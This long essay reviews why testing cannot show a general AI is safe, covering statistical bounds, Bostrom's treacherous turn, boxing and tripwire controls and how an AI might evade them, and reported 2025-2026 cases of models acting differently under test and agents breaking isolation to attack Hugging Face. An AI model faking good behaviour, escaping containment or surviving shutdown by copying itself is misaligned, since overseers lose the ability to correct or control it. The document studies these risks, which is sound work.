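Another reason is that the ways people teach each other to behave may not work on a machine. Greater intelligence may not give it better goals either. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI, conjectured in 2007 that it would, on the grounds that more intelligent people commit fewer crimes. MIRI replies with the example of Bostrom's paperclip maker, which could be superintelligent and still have making paperclips as its only goal.

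Programmers might write "don't deceive" into the system, perhaps as "don't communicate information you believe to be false". This wording leaves out much of what a child learns when learning not to lie, such as that people can deceive by keeping quiet or by being misleadingly literal. Or the programmers might train the system to bring about scenes in which people are smiling at a camera. Harmless early results would be a poor guide to what came later, because a powerful search could find ways to produce smiles that would never occur to a growing child.

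MIRI expected a formal proof about an AGI to provide very strong probabilistic evidence but not certainty, because the proof's assumptions might be false.

### Three thousand clean trials

If a system never fails in a large number n of independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If p is the probability of failure on each trial, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher failure rate would make a run without failures even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.1%.

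Medical researchers have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming to have done series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications.

At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures every day. The test does not imply that this many will happen. The bound is a ceiling, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* includes a warning that using such ceilings in further calculations, in an effort to be conservative, may backfire. But much lower failure rates would also cause many failures at this scale, and the test would usually miss them:

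| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 3,000 trials | Expected failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 10 |

To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need thirty million clean trials, equal to three days of real use. Some products get far more traffic than this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* reported that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024. The harm also depends on the kind of failure. A thousand badly translated menus a day would be a nuisance, but one set of working instructions for a chemical weapon could kill many people.

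The calculation assumes independent trials, but test prompts often come in families of near-copies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a standard correction. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between responses in the same family, they provide roughly as much information as 880 independent prompts.

More importantly for the argument from generality, the bound applies only to the kind of trial the testers ran. If a surgeon has performed 3,000 gallbladder operations without a death, that limits the likely risk of her next gallbladder operation, but not the risk of her operating on a heart. Kaur makes the point mathematically. If a model fails only on a certain kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of real use, it will almost certainly pass the test and then fail nearly every time in use.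 Without some assumption about how the test resembles real use, a clean result therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. More prompts of the same kind would not change this. Testers cannot deliberately include the contexts that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because nobody has envisioned them.

### Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

Narrow systems have both of these problems. At NASA in the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example system could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, testers running a single copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still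 wait 114 years.

Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this, because the remaining bugs take longer and longer to appear. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failure rate after each repair. According to the curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Two other reliability researchers, Littlewood and Strigini, had made a similar case at about the same time. When they returned to it twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that the basic message still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate very long tests, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulation and whether it would detect a wrong answer. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even the international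 standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software, acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Narrow systems also face situations that nobody tested. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. US accident investigators found that the software's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross in such places. Image classifiers have the same weakness. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves describe an airport luggage scanner that must withstand people searching for a shape that would hide a pistol from the scanner when placed next to it. A random sample of suitcases would almost never contain one. Their mortgage model is also narrow, and the bank did not foresee how it would fail.

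Narrow and general systems differ by degree in the number of contexts they face. They differ more sharply in what engineers can fall back on when testing is not enough. Butler and Finelli point out that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. For some simple systems, engineers may be able to show that the software is very probably free of faults, which Littlewood and Strigini distinguish from showing that it has a low failure rate. They mention nuclear protection systems that could in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. They think it absurd to expect the same limits to apply to an air traffic control system, which is much larger and more interconnected.

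A self-driving car on a public road is harder to specify than flight software because the people around it behave unpredictably. Its makers can still restrict it to particular streets and weather, and they can add a rule for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The makers of an AGI would have no complete specification to check the system against. They could restrict it to a few well-understood tasks, but it would then lose the generality that made it valuable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are therefore right that safety methods have to change somewhere between flight software and AGI. They are less convincing if they mean that the change happens all at once when a system becomes general, because a car on an open road is already difficult to specify completely.

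A system that understands its testers and acts on that knowledge is a better candidate for a difference in kind. A luggage scanner may face hostile people, but it does not try to mislead its testers. But being able to do many tasks does not by itself give a system a reason to mislead them. Showing that it has such a reason requires a further argument about what the system is trying to achieve.

### How evaluators test general-purpose models

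Before releasing a new model, a company typically assembles a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, scores the responses, and compares the results with earlier models or a fixed threshold. It then publishes the results in a system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, examined eight widely used sets of test prompts and calculated what conclusions they could support.

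If a harm occurs in 1% of responses, a test needs 299 clean trials to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%, and seven of the eight prompt sets are big enough. If the harm occurs in one response in a thousand, the test needs 2,995 trials, but the largest set has only 2,100 prompts. At one in 100,000, it needs almost 300,000 trials. Kaur had to assume these harm rates because few published measurements exist. The sets also measure different things, and one of them tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. The calculation still shows why the same test can be adequate for a common fault and nearly useless for a rare, catastrophic one. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends that laboratories rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger prompt sets.

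It is also unclear how well the prompts represent what people will actually ask. Kaur compared two of the best-known sets with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Some difference is to be expected, because the queries came from ordinary users and the tests were supposed to imitate attackers. But Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so outsiders cannot check how good the imitation is.

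Researchers have found ways to forecast rare harmful answers from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. This probability is often small but above zero, even for prompts that a model nearly always refuses. They fitted a line to how the ten highest probabilities in the test grew with the number of prompts, then extended the line to much larger numbers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

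A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is far better than having no information about the other 89,100 prompts. But the method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that developers can partly meet this condition by using data from a trial release, though that does not account for changes in use over time. The method can therefore forecast how often a model will fail on many more requests of a familiar kind, but not on requests of unfamiliar kinds.

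Asking each question only once can also hide failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers collected 100 responses for each configuration they tested. About 5.5% of responses failed even at a temperature of zero, the setting for the least random output. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also uses repeated sampling, and estimates failures in deployment by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. By this estimate, models with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold or more in expected failures. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper gives separate results for harmful answers alone, for those plus other failures to refuse, and for both plus gibberish.

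An average can also mislead by hiding where mistakes are concentrated. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that when 34 models answered a set of medical questions, the dangerous mistakes were concentrated in a small number of questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them made an error that the researchers classed as high-risk. A doctor who asked that question and checked the answer with a different model would probably have received a second wrong answer.

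People who try to break a model can learn more than they would from a fixed list of prompts, because they can adapt each attempt to the last response. In Kaur's illustrative calculation, a team's methods would succeed against nine in ten unsafe models and one in ten safe ones. If the team fails, that single result is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed test for a one-in-a-thousand harm. If the methods would succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models, the same result provides no evidence of safety.

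To know which case they are in, the team must first try their methods on a model they know is unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. The comparison also becomes unreliable if models behave differently when they detect a test.

Agents make this harder because they take many actions in a row. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) proves how tightly a clean test record can bound the risk of a long sequence of actions. The bound depends on an additional model of how harmful failures are, which the record does not supply.

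### Understanding what people mean

These results support the claim that testing alone cannot make a general system safe. Another part of the argument fits today's systems less well. Researchers in the 1990s and 2000s expected that programmers would have to spell out what people want, and MIRI considered it "hopelessly difficult" to write a universally safe set of decision rules by hand. Nobody wrote such rules for today's language models, which learned instead from an immense amount of human writing, including many examples of what people ask for, what they mean by it and what upsets them. Weld and Etzioni's software agent needed an explicit constraint to keep it from deleting protected files, but a language model asked to free up disk space can usually infer that its user would mind losing family photographs.

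This understanding is uneven. Kaur cites published attacks in which a model refuses a request but complies when the attacker puts it in the past tense, translates it, encodes it or presents it as role-play. A person who knew why the request was dangerous would not be fooled by a change of tense. Kaur concludes that a model may learn to refuse certain wordings without learning to avoid the harm. Another possibility is that the model recognises the harm in both versions but has learned to refuse only one. The attacks alone do not show which explanation is correct, and each would need a different remedy.

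Following Bostrom, MIRI's post had allowed for an agent that comes to understand human psychology better than its programmers do, yet still behaves badly because its goals reflect their coding mistakes. The post also recommends that systems learn what their users want over time, since nobody could write it all down at the start. The success of language models at interpreting requests is therefore evidence against the view that programmers must define every human value by hand, but it is much weaker evidence that a model will act on what it understands.

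Claude Opus 5's conduct in the simulated vending business illustrates the gap. The model could very probably recognise that customers expect refunds for valid complaints and that inventing supplier bids is dishonest. If so, a fuller description of honest business would have added little, and its developers would have needed a way to find out whether it would act on that knowledge when dishonesty was profitable.

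## Why did Bostrom think testing and correction would not be enough?

A company that doubts whether its model will act on what it understands can watch the model and correct it when it behaves badly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that this would fail with a sufficiently capable agent that had the wrong goals. Such an agent would behave well while people could still correct it, so they would see nothing to correct. It would behave badly only once they could no longer stop it.

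Bostrom had called superintelligence a separate problem in 2003, and Omohundro had explained in 2008 why even a chess robot might resist being switched off. The book combined such ideas into one argument and brought it to a much larger audience. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) calls the book highly influential and lists the warnings that followed it, including Elon Musk's remark that AI is our "biggest existential threat". It also notes that many people who work on AI do not share the worry. Goertzel (2015), in a review essay also called *Superintelligence*, thought Yudkowsky had already presented all the book's big ideas, though less carefully.

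### Goals, means and power

Bostrom's argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, developers cannot count on a system to acquire good goals just by becoming more intelligent. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it is not by itself a reason to expect a bad goal.

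Bostrom then relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any agent would seek certain means to its goals. These include self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources, according to Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Even a modest goal might lead an agent to seek them. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Because the agent can never be completely certain that it has made ten, it always has something to gain by checking again with better equipment, and nothing to gain by stopping. The notes also mention goals that would make this less likely, such as those that take few resources to achieve or concern only the near future.

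Rewording the goal may not help. Goertzel quotes Bostrom's examples of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The AI paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. *Superintelligence 12* summarises Bostrom's view that the AI would know nobody meant this but would still have the goal of making people smile.

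This would matter little if people could overpower the machine. But Bostrom argued that an AI good at AI research might improve itself very quickly, and that the first to do so might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. People would then be obstacles to its goals and a source of material it could use. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) quotes Bostrom as calling existential catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" of such rapid self-improvement. Whether progress would be that sudden is much disputed.

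### The treacherous turn

Developers might still hope to discover a bad goal by testing the system before they release it. Bostrom replied with a story, also available separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, driverless trucks occasionally crash and military drones occasionally fire at civilians over several decades. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgment, so engineers build more intelligent machines, which have fewer accidents. People conclude from good data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then test a general AI in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the world, and it behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, with fatal results.

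The people in the story read the data correctly, but they mistakenly extend the trend to a machine that behaves well for a different reason. A more intelligent self-driving truck crashes less because it drives better, whereas a more intelligent general agent with a hidden goal may pass more tests because it is better at working out what the testers want to see.

Some treacherous turns would involve no deception at first. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. Initially, it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money. Later it realises that it could please the sponsor more reliably by putting electrodes in his brain. Until then it has nothing to hide, so even a perfect lie detector would not reveal the danger. If it has this idea while it is still weak, it may keep quiet until nobody can stop it.

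Bostrom also imagined an AI that doesn't mind being replaced, because it expects its successor to have a similar goal. It might deliberately malfunction in a way that makes its engineers think they have learned something important. They would then trust the next system more than they should.

The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), considered the chapter containing these arguments the most important. He expected critics to challenge its reasoning, but thought that if Bostrom was right, there was something truly disturbing about creating such machines.

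### When would an agent turn?

Suppose an agent values compliance at 10, a successful rebellion at 100 and being caught at 0. If it thinks a rebellion has probability p of succeeding, the expected value of rebelling is 100p, so it will comply as long as p is below 10%. If p rises from 9% to 11%, an agent that did everything its developers asked will turn on them. Its goals will not have changed, and its developers may have noticed only a slight improvement in its abilities.

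Below 10%, this agent acts exactly as a well-meaning agent would. How much its good behaviour should reassure observers is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a well-meaning agent would pass a test divided by the probability that a treacherous one would. If both are certain to pass, the ratio is 1, so observers who initially gave the agent a 50% chance of being well-meaning should still do so after 3,000 clean tests. That many clean tests would, however, put an upper bound of about 0.1% on an ordinary failure rate.

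Testing could still rule out other bad agents. Suppose observers think an agent has a 50% chance of being well-meaning, a 30% chance of being treacherous and a 20% chance of having bad goals that it cannot hide. If it passes, they can rule out the last possibility, and the chance that it is well-meaning rises to 50/80, or 62.5%. More tests of the same kind will not raise that chance further.

These results depend on the treacherous agent never making a mistake. If it gave itself away in one test in a thousand, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests. A clean record would be about 20 times as likely from a well-meaning agent as from a treacherous one, and would raise the observers' confidence that the agent was well-meaning from 50% to about 95%. But if a treacherous agent gave itself away only once in 100,000 tests, 3,000 clean tests would barely change their confidence.

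The example also assumes that the agent has stable goals. Developers usually keep training a system, and each round may change its goals. An agent that waits for an opportunity may therefore have different goals when the opportunity comes. Bostrom expected capable agents to protect their goals from change, but an agent would have to be able to do this while its developers were still training it.

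It also needs foresight, because an agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to give up a small gain today for a larger one next year.

The agent must also estimate its chance of success accurately. If it rebels because it thinks it has a 20% chance when the true figure is 1%, it will probably get caught, and its developers will learn its goals. If it can't tell whether an opportunity is real, it may be more cautious. Suppose an opening would give it a 50% chance of success if real, but it thinks there is an 85% chance that the opening is a test. It then estimates its overall chance at 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5%, and complies. If it can recognise that the opening is real, its estimate rises to 50%, and it rebels. The ability to recognise tests would therefore help a treacherous agent pass them and know when it was safe to stop pretending.

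### Two principal-agent problems

A principal-agent problem arises when one person relies on another who has different interests and knows more about what is going on. In a summary of Bostrom's ninth chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher gives the example of hiring someone to find you a house. You can't easily check how many houses they looked at or how hard they negotiated. They won't have to live in the house and may mostly want their fee.

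Bostrom identified two such problems in a project to build a superintelligence. The first is between the sponsors and the engineers. A government or investor needs the engineers to build what it is paying for, but they might prefer to build something else or cut corners. The second, which Danaher's summary calls the control problem, is between the engineers and the AI.

People have long experience with the first problem. Shareholders, for example, pay managers partly in company stock so that both gain when the company does well, and they appoint boards to watch the managers. These remedies often fail, but a manager who cheats the shareholders still depends on other people. She needs a bank to accept the money and colleagues to keep quiet, and if a court convicts her, she can't overpower the police.

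The second problem is new because a sufficiently capable AI might not depend on anyone. Danaher asks whether engineers can still make the AI pursue their goals once its intelligence and competence pass a certain threshold. Past that threshold, punishment might be impossible, and earlier good behaviour might have been an act. Employees can put on an act too, but employers know from experience roughly what employees want and how well they can lie, and nobody has that experience with a superintelligence.

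So the second problem becomes a new kind of problem when the agent can defeat the people who supervise it, not merely when the agent is a machine. The human principals of the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office could read its messages, refuse its purchases and replace it, which is more control than most employers have over their staff.

### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom thought developers had to solve the second problem before they had a superintelligence. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the book, explains that an AI would resist changes to its final goals once it was running, so people would get only one chance to give it the right ones.

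Of Bostrom's two kinds of solution, capability control limits a system's abilities and motivation selection shapes its goals. Danaher describes four methods of capability control and Bostrom's doubts about each:

| Method | How it would work | Bostrom's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Isolate the AI physically, or restrict the information that goes in and out | It might find an unexpected way to communicate, or persuade someone to release it |
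| Incentives | Arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals best | It might distrust the people who control the rewards |
| Stunting | Give it slow hardware, little memory or little data | Too much stunting makes it useless, and too little leaves it dangerous |
| Tripwires | Shut it down if it tries to escape, gains a worrying ability or starts to change its goals | It might evade the detectors, or impatient developers might undermine them |

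A boxed AI with no robot arms or internet connection might still generate radio waves by moving electrons in its circuits. A Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, might prevent this, but Danaher asks how many readers had thought of the radio waves before Bostrom mentioned them. The most extreme box would let the AI answer questions only with "yes" or "no". This would make it harder for the AI to manipulate its gatekeepers, but would also make the AI much less useful.

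Stunting can also fail unexpectedly. Developers might let an AI see only facts about peptide chemistry, for example, but a superintelligence might infer a good deal about the rest of the world from those facts or by reasoning alone.

In Bostrom's most elaborate incentive scheme, the AI's final goal is to receive secret sequences of numbers called reward tokens. Its owners create the tokens in advance and will destroy them if it tries to take them. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the value it could ever obtain, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI has at least a 2% chance of losing the next token if it rebels, and less than a 1% chance if it cooperates. By cooperating, it can expect more than 0.99 × 99%, or 98.01%, of the maximum value from the first token alone. If losing that token means losing everything, it can expect at most 98% by rebelling, so cooperating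 is better by a very narrow margin.

In the earlier example, the scheme raises the value of compliance from 10 to about 99, so the agent needs a chance of success above 99% before rebellion is worthwhile. Bostrom doubted this would be reliable. The AI might worry that the people rewarding it would fall ill, make a mistake or lose power to a government that cancelled the arrangement, and so it might take dangerous precautions. People might also be unable to tell whether its work had benefited them, and therefore whether it had earned its token.

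Bostrom described four kinds of motivation selection. Developers could state the right rules or goals directly, or give the AI only modest ambitions. They could also specify a process for the AI to discover the right values, as Yudkowsky had proposed with coherent extrapolated volition. Or they could start with something whose motives were already good, such as a human mind, and make it more intelligent.

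Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary measure that could at best support motivation selection. An AI has to affect the world to be useful, and every way it can help also gives it some opportunity to do harm. The restrictions would also have to hold against an increasingly capable agent, while the people enforcing them stayed much the same. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, therefore moves from the weakness of capability control to the need for methods based on the system's values.

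*Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, adds that boxing an AI may only delay the problem, because somebody less careful can build an unrestricted one that overtakes it. It also raises the possibility that this is too pessimistic, since a restricted AI might be almost as useful as an unrestricted one, or might help people reach a safer situation. Boxing could then be enough as a temporary measure.

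Bostrom's argument also implies a weakness in motivation selection, because an AI with good goals and a treacherous one will both pass developers' tests. Developers who choose this approach therefore need evidence about the AI's goals other than its good behavior.

### Could people switch it off or teach it morals?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that greater intelligence would bring as much power as Bostrom expected. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it was more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice, but do not rule over them. He also pointed out that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything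 the faster one can, given ten times as long.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that saving time was exactly the advantage that worried Bostrom, who thought an AI might think a million times faster than a person. MIRI conceded that speed would help less if the AI's next discovery required a new particle accelerator, because somebody would have to build it, and that would make the AI's progress easier to monitor. The same would be true of any plan that required factories or laboratory experiments. Speed would be a great advantage, but Bostrom needs further reasons to show it would be decisive.

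Davis thought an off switch would be easy to provide. Engineers could hide a device inside a robot that would cut the power or set off a small grenade when it received a signal. The robot would be unable to reach the device or find out how it worked. This would be a good defence against a machine that openly disobeyed. But a treacherous agent would give nobody a reason to send the signal until it had found a way to survive the shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to another computer.

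Davis took the risk seriously. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons, and he did not object to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence.

Davis was more confident about ethics. An AI that was very good at manipulating people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he did not see why making it follow their morality would then be difficult. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people, all of them dead so that the AI could not change their minds, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

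MIRI answered that an AI could understand people's motives without sharing them, just as a person can understand a stranger's. It also saw a problem with when to give the instruction. If programmers gave it before the AI understood people, they would have to define terms such as "disapprove" in code, but if they waited, they would already need some reason to trust the AI to obey. Language models can now interpret the instruction in ordinary English, but people still need a reason to trust them to obey it.

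Häggström discusses a related objection from the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They argued that a superintelligence must be extremely good at ethical reasoning, since by definition it greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. Häggström defends Bostrom's argument. The objection succeeds only if anyone who reasons well about ethics must also want to act on the conclusions, which philosophers have disputed for centuries.

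### Would engineers notice in time?

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, expected engineers to reprogram any AI that did not satisfy them. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, on his blog The Technium, he called this an engineering problem. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, and when one did, they would change its algorithms. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI that nobody could alter, and he could not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable.

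Bostrom argued in 2003 that a machine would protect its goals, which counters the last point. Kelly's plan also requires engineers to know that something is wrong. It suits machines that fail visibly, as most do.

Agar, a philosopher, gave reasons to expect AI systems to fail openly too. He said Bostrom's thought experiments supported the claim that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted to exterminate them, but not the claim that AI research is likely to produce one.

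Agar expected the first autonomous AIs to be clumsy. They might know a great deal but be bad at acting on it, like Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson could name New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. If a clumsy AI had a bad goal, people would probably notice. An AI built to study the causes of cancer, but whose goal was to give people cancer, might advise everyone nearby to smoke more and use sunbeds. Programmers would then have many chances to rewrite the faulty code before AIs became skilled. Agar also expected AIs to restrain each other, as members of a human community do.

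In the numerical example, Agar's clumsy agents would rebel when their real chance of success was far below 10%, because they would misjudge it. This would help people greatly as long as developers corrected the agents' goals. If developers only trained away the misconduct they happened to see, the agent might keep the same goal and learn more about what developers were checking. Agar compares the process to bringing up a child, and parents face the same difficulty, since a child punished for lying may become either more honest or better at lying.

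### Is a treacherous agent likely?

Goertzel accepted that a treacherous turn was possible but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He pointed out that the laws of physics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, yet nobody worries much about that. He complained that Bostrom, in his thesis of instrumental convergence, did not specify whether a "wide range" of goals meant 90% of them or 0.01%. He also argued that developers build a particular system, teach it and work with it, rather than choosing a mind at random from all the possible ones.

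Bostrom could reply that the stakes are high enough to justify precautions even if the probability of catastrophe is low. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it does not justify expecting catastrophe. Goertzel objected to the book mainly because he thought it encouraged readers to expect one.

He also suspected that people who expected machines to seek survival were projecting animal instincts onto them. *Superintelligence 12* quotes a similar complaint from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He accused such writers of attributing "a parochial alpha-male psychology" to intelligence, and said that being smart is not the same as wanting something. That last remark is close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom expected a machine to find power useful, not to enjoy it. In his example of an AI that malfunctions on purpose, the AI has no attachment to survival.

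In a 2020 podcast interview, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even if many possible designs would behave destructively, engineers are unlikely to choose them. He also expected engineers to get better at giving systems the right goals as they made them more capable. If a household robot breaks the furniture, for example, its makers will fix it or fail to sell it.

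But engineers can select only for what they observe, and a treacherous agent would perform as well as a good one. Agar explains Bostrom's worry by comparing it to natural selection, which favoured people who enjoyed sex because sex led to children. People then invented contraception, which let them have the pleasure without the children. Training might likewise produce a system whose goal is something that merely accompanied good performance. Garfinkel thought nobody had yet worked out this newer argument in enough detail.

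The reply to Garfinkel shows that selection might fail to remove a treacherous agent, but not that training would create one. Goertzel had suggested investigating this with simulations and experiments on AIs below human level, to find out under what conditions they turn on people.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models sometimes recognised when they were being tested and misbehaved less when they did. Training had made covert misconduct much rarer, but it had also made the models more likely to mention that someone might be testing them. This made it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better motives and how much from better recognition of tests.

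This supports one of the assumptions behind the treacherous turn, since a model that recognises tests has some information about whether misbehaving would succeed. It also makes good test results less informative, which is a practical problem for anyone who tests models. But it does not show that the models had stable goals or were waiting for an opportunity, since schoolchildren also behave better when a teacher is in the room, usually without any longer-term plan.

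In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from each other, but they had found a way to exchange messages. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked.

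That motive fits instrumental convergence quite well, because an agent is likely to benefit from knowing how the scorer works, whatever it is trying to achieve in a test. These agents were willing to attack another company to find out. But in METR's account, they were trying to succeed in a test. They were more like Agar's clumsy agents than Bostrom's patient one, because they did not behave well while waiting to become strong enough to prevail, and they failed.

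People detected the attack and responded. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Kelly's claim that no AI had made its creators regret a decision was clearly out of date by then, but his prediction that engineers would step in had come true. They stepped in late, though, since OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

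Bostrom's story of the trucks and drones also includes accidents that people investigate and fix, so a successful correction in 2026 does not refute him. The real test results are a greater problem for him. In his story, tests of the general AI become more and more reassuring until its release, but the real results were alarming while developers could still stop training, which gave them the kind of opportunity that Agar expected. If such incidents become rarer as models improve, the models may have acquired better goals or learned to avoid detection, and developers will need something besides the models' behaviour to tell which.

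## How did the distinction shape research agendas?

A theory of how a model reasons might reveal its goals if its behaviour can't. In December 2014, a few months after *Superintelligence* came out, MIRI published a research agenda meant to lead towards such a theory. Three more agendas followed within two years. The researchers agreed that AI could become dangerous, but they had different machines in mind, and this affected which problems they chose. Some were thinking of a superhuman machine of unknown design, and others of better versions of existing learning systems.

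### A theory for machines of unknown design

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) assumed very little about the future system except that it would reason better than people. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, so in this agenda the word referred only to machines that did not exist. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) gives the agenda's original title as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".

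They set out three challenges: to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, to specify good goals, and to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. This gave them six research topics:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.
- Decision theory: what an ideal decision-maker would do.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason well without working out everything that follows from what one knows.
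- Vingean reflection: how to reason about an agent more intelligent than oneself.
- Error tolerance: how to remove an agent's reasons to deceive or resist its programmers.
- Value specification: how an agent could learn what to value.

Much of this research was very abstract. Suppose someone wants a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond by its exact atomic structure. The machine may model the world as a program that simulates quantum physics, in which nothing is labelled "atom". It then needs a way to find the diamonds in its model. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification. It arises even for diamond, which is much easier to define than human happiness.

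Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory because they did not trust tests. In a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, a program that evolved circuit designs had to produce an oscillator. One of its solutions used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have shown this. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligence to find much stranger solutions.

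Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model for a good theory. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of possible moves. The full tree is too big for any computer, but programmers can use the ideal to understand what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's paper, which suggests how long this might take.

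Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could work on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help align a system without making it more capable. They also preferred problems that people could not safely leave to an AI. An AI with reasons to deceive its programmers, for example, can't be trusted to design a system without such reasons.

MIRI wanted to work on neglected problems, so its agenda left out program verification, which it considered "absolutely crucial", because a lively community was already working on it. The agenda therefore overlapped little with ordinary safety engineering, but its choice of topics is not evidence that ordinary methods would be useless for AGI. A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced machines. He thought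 safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was a great help in thinking about safety.

### Short-term and long-term research in one document

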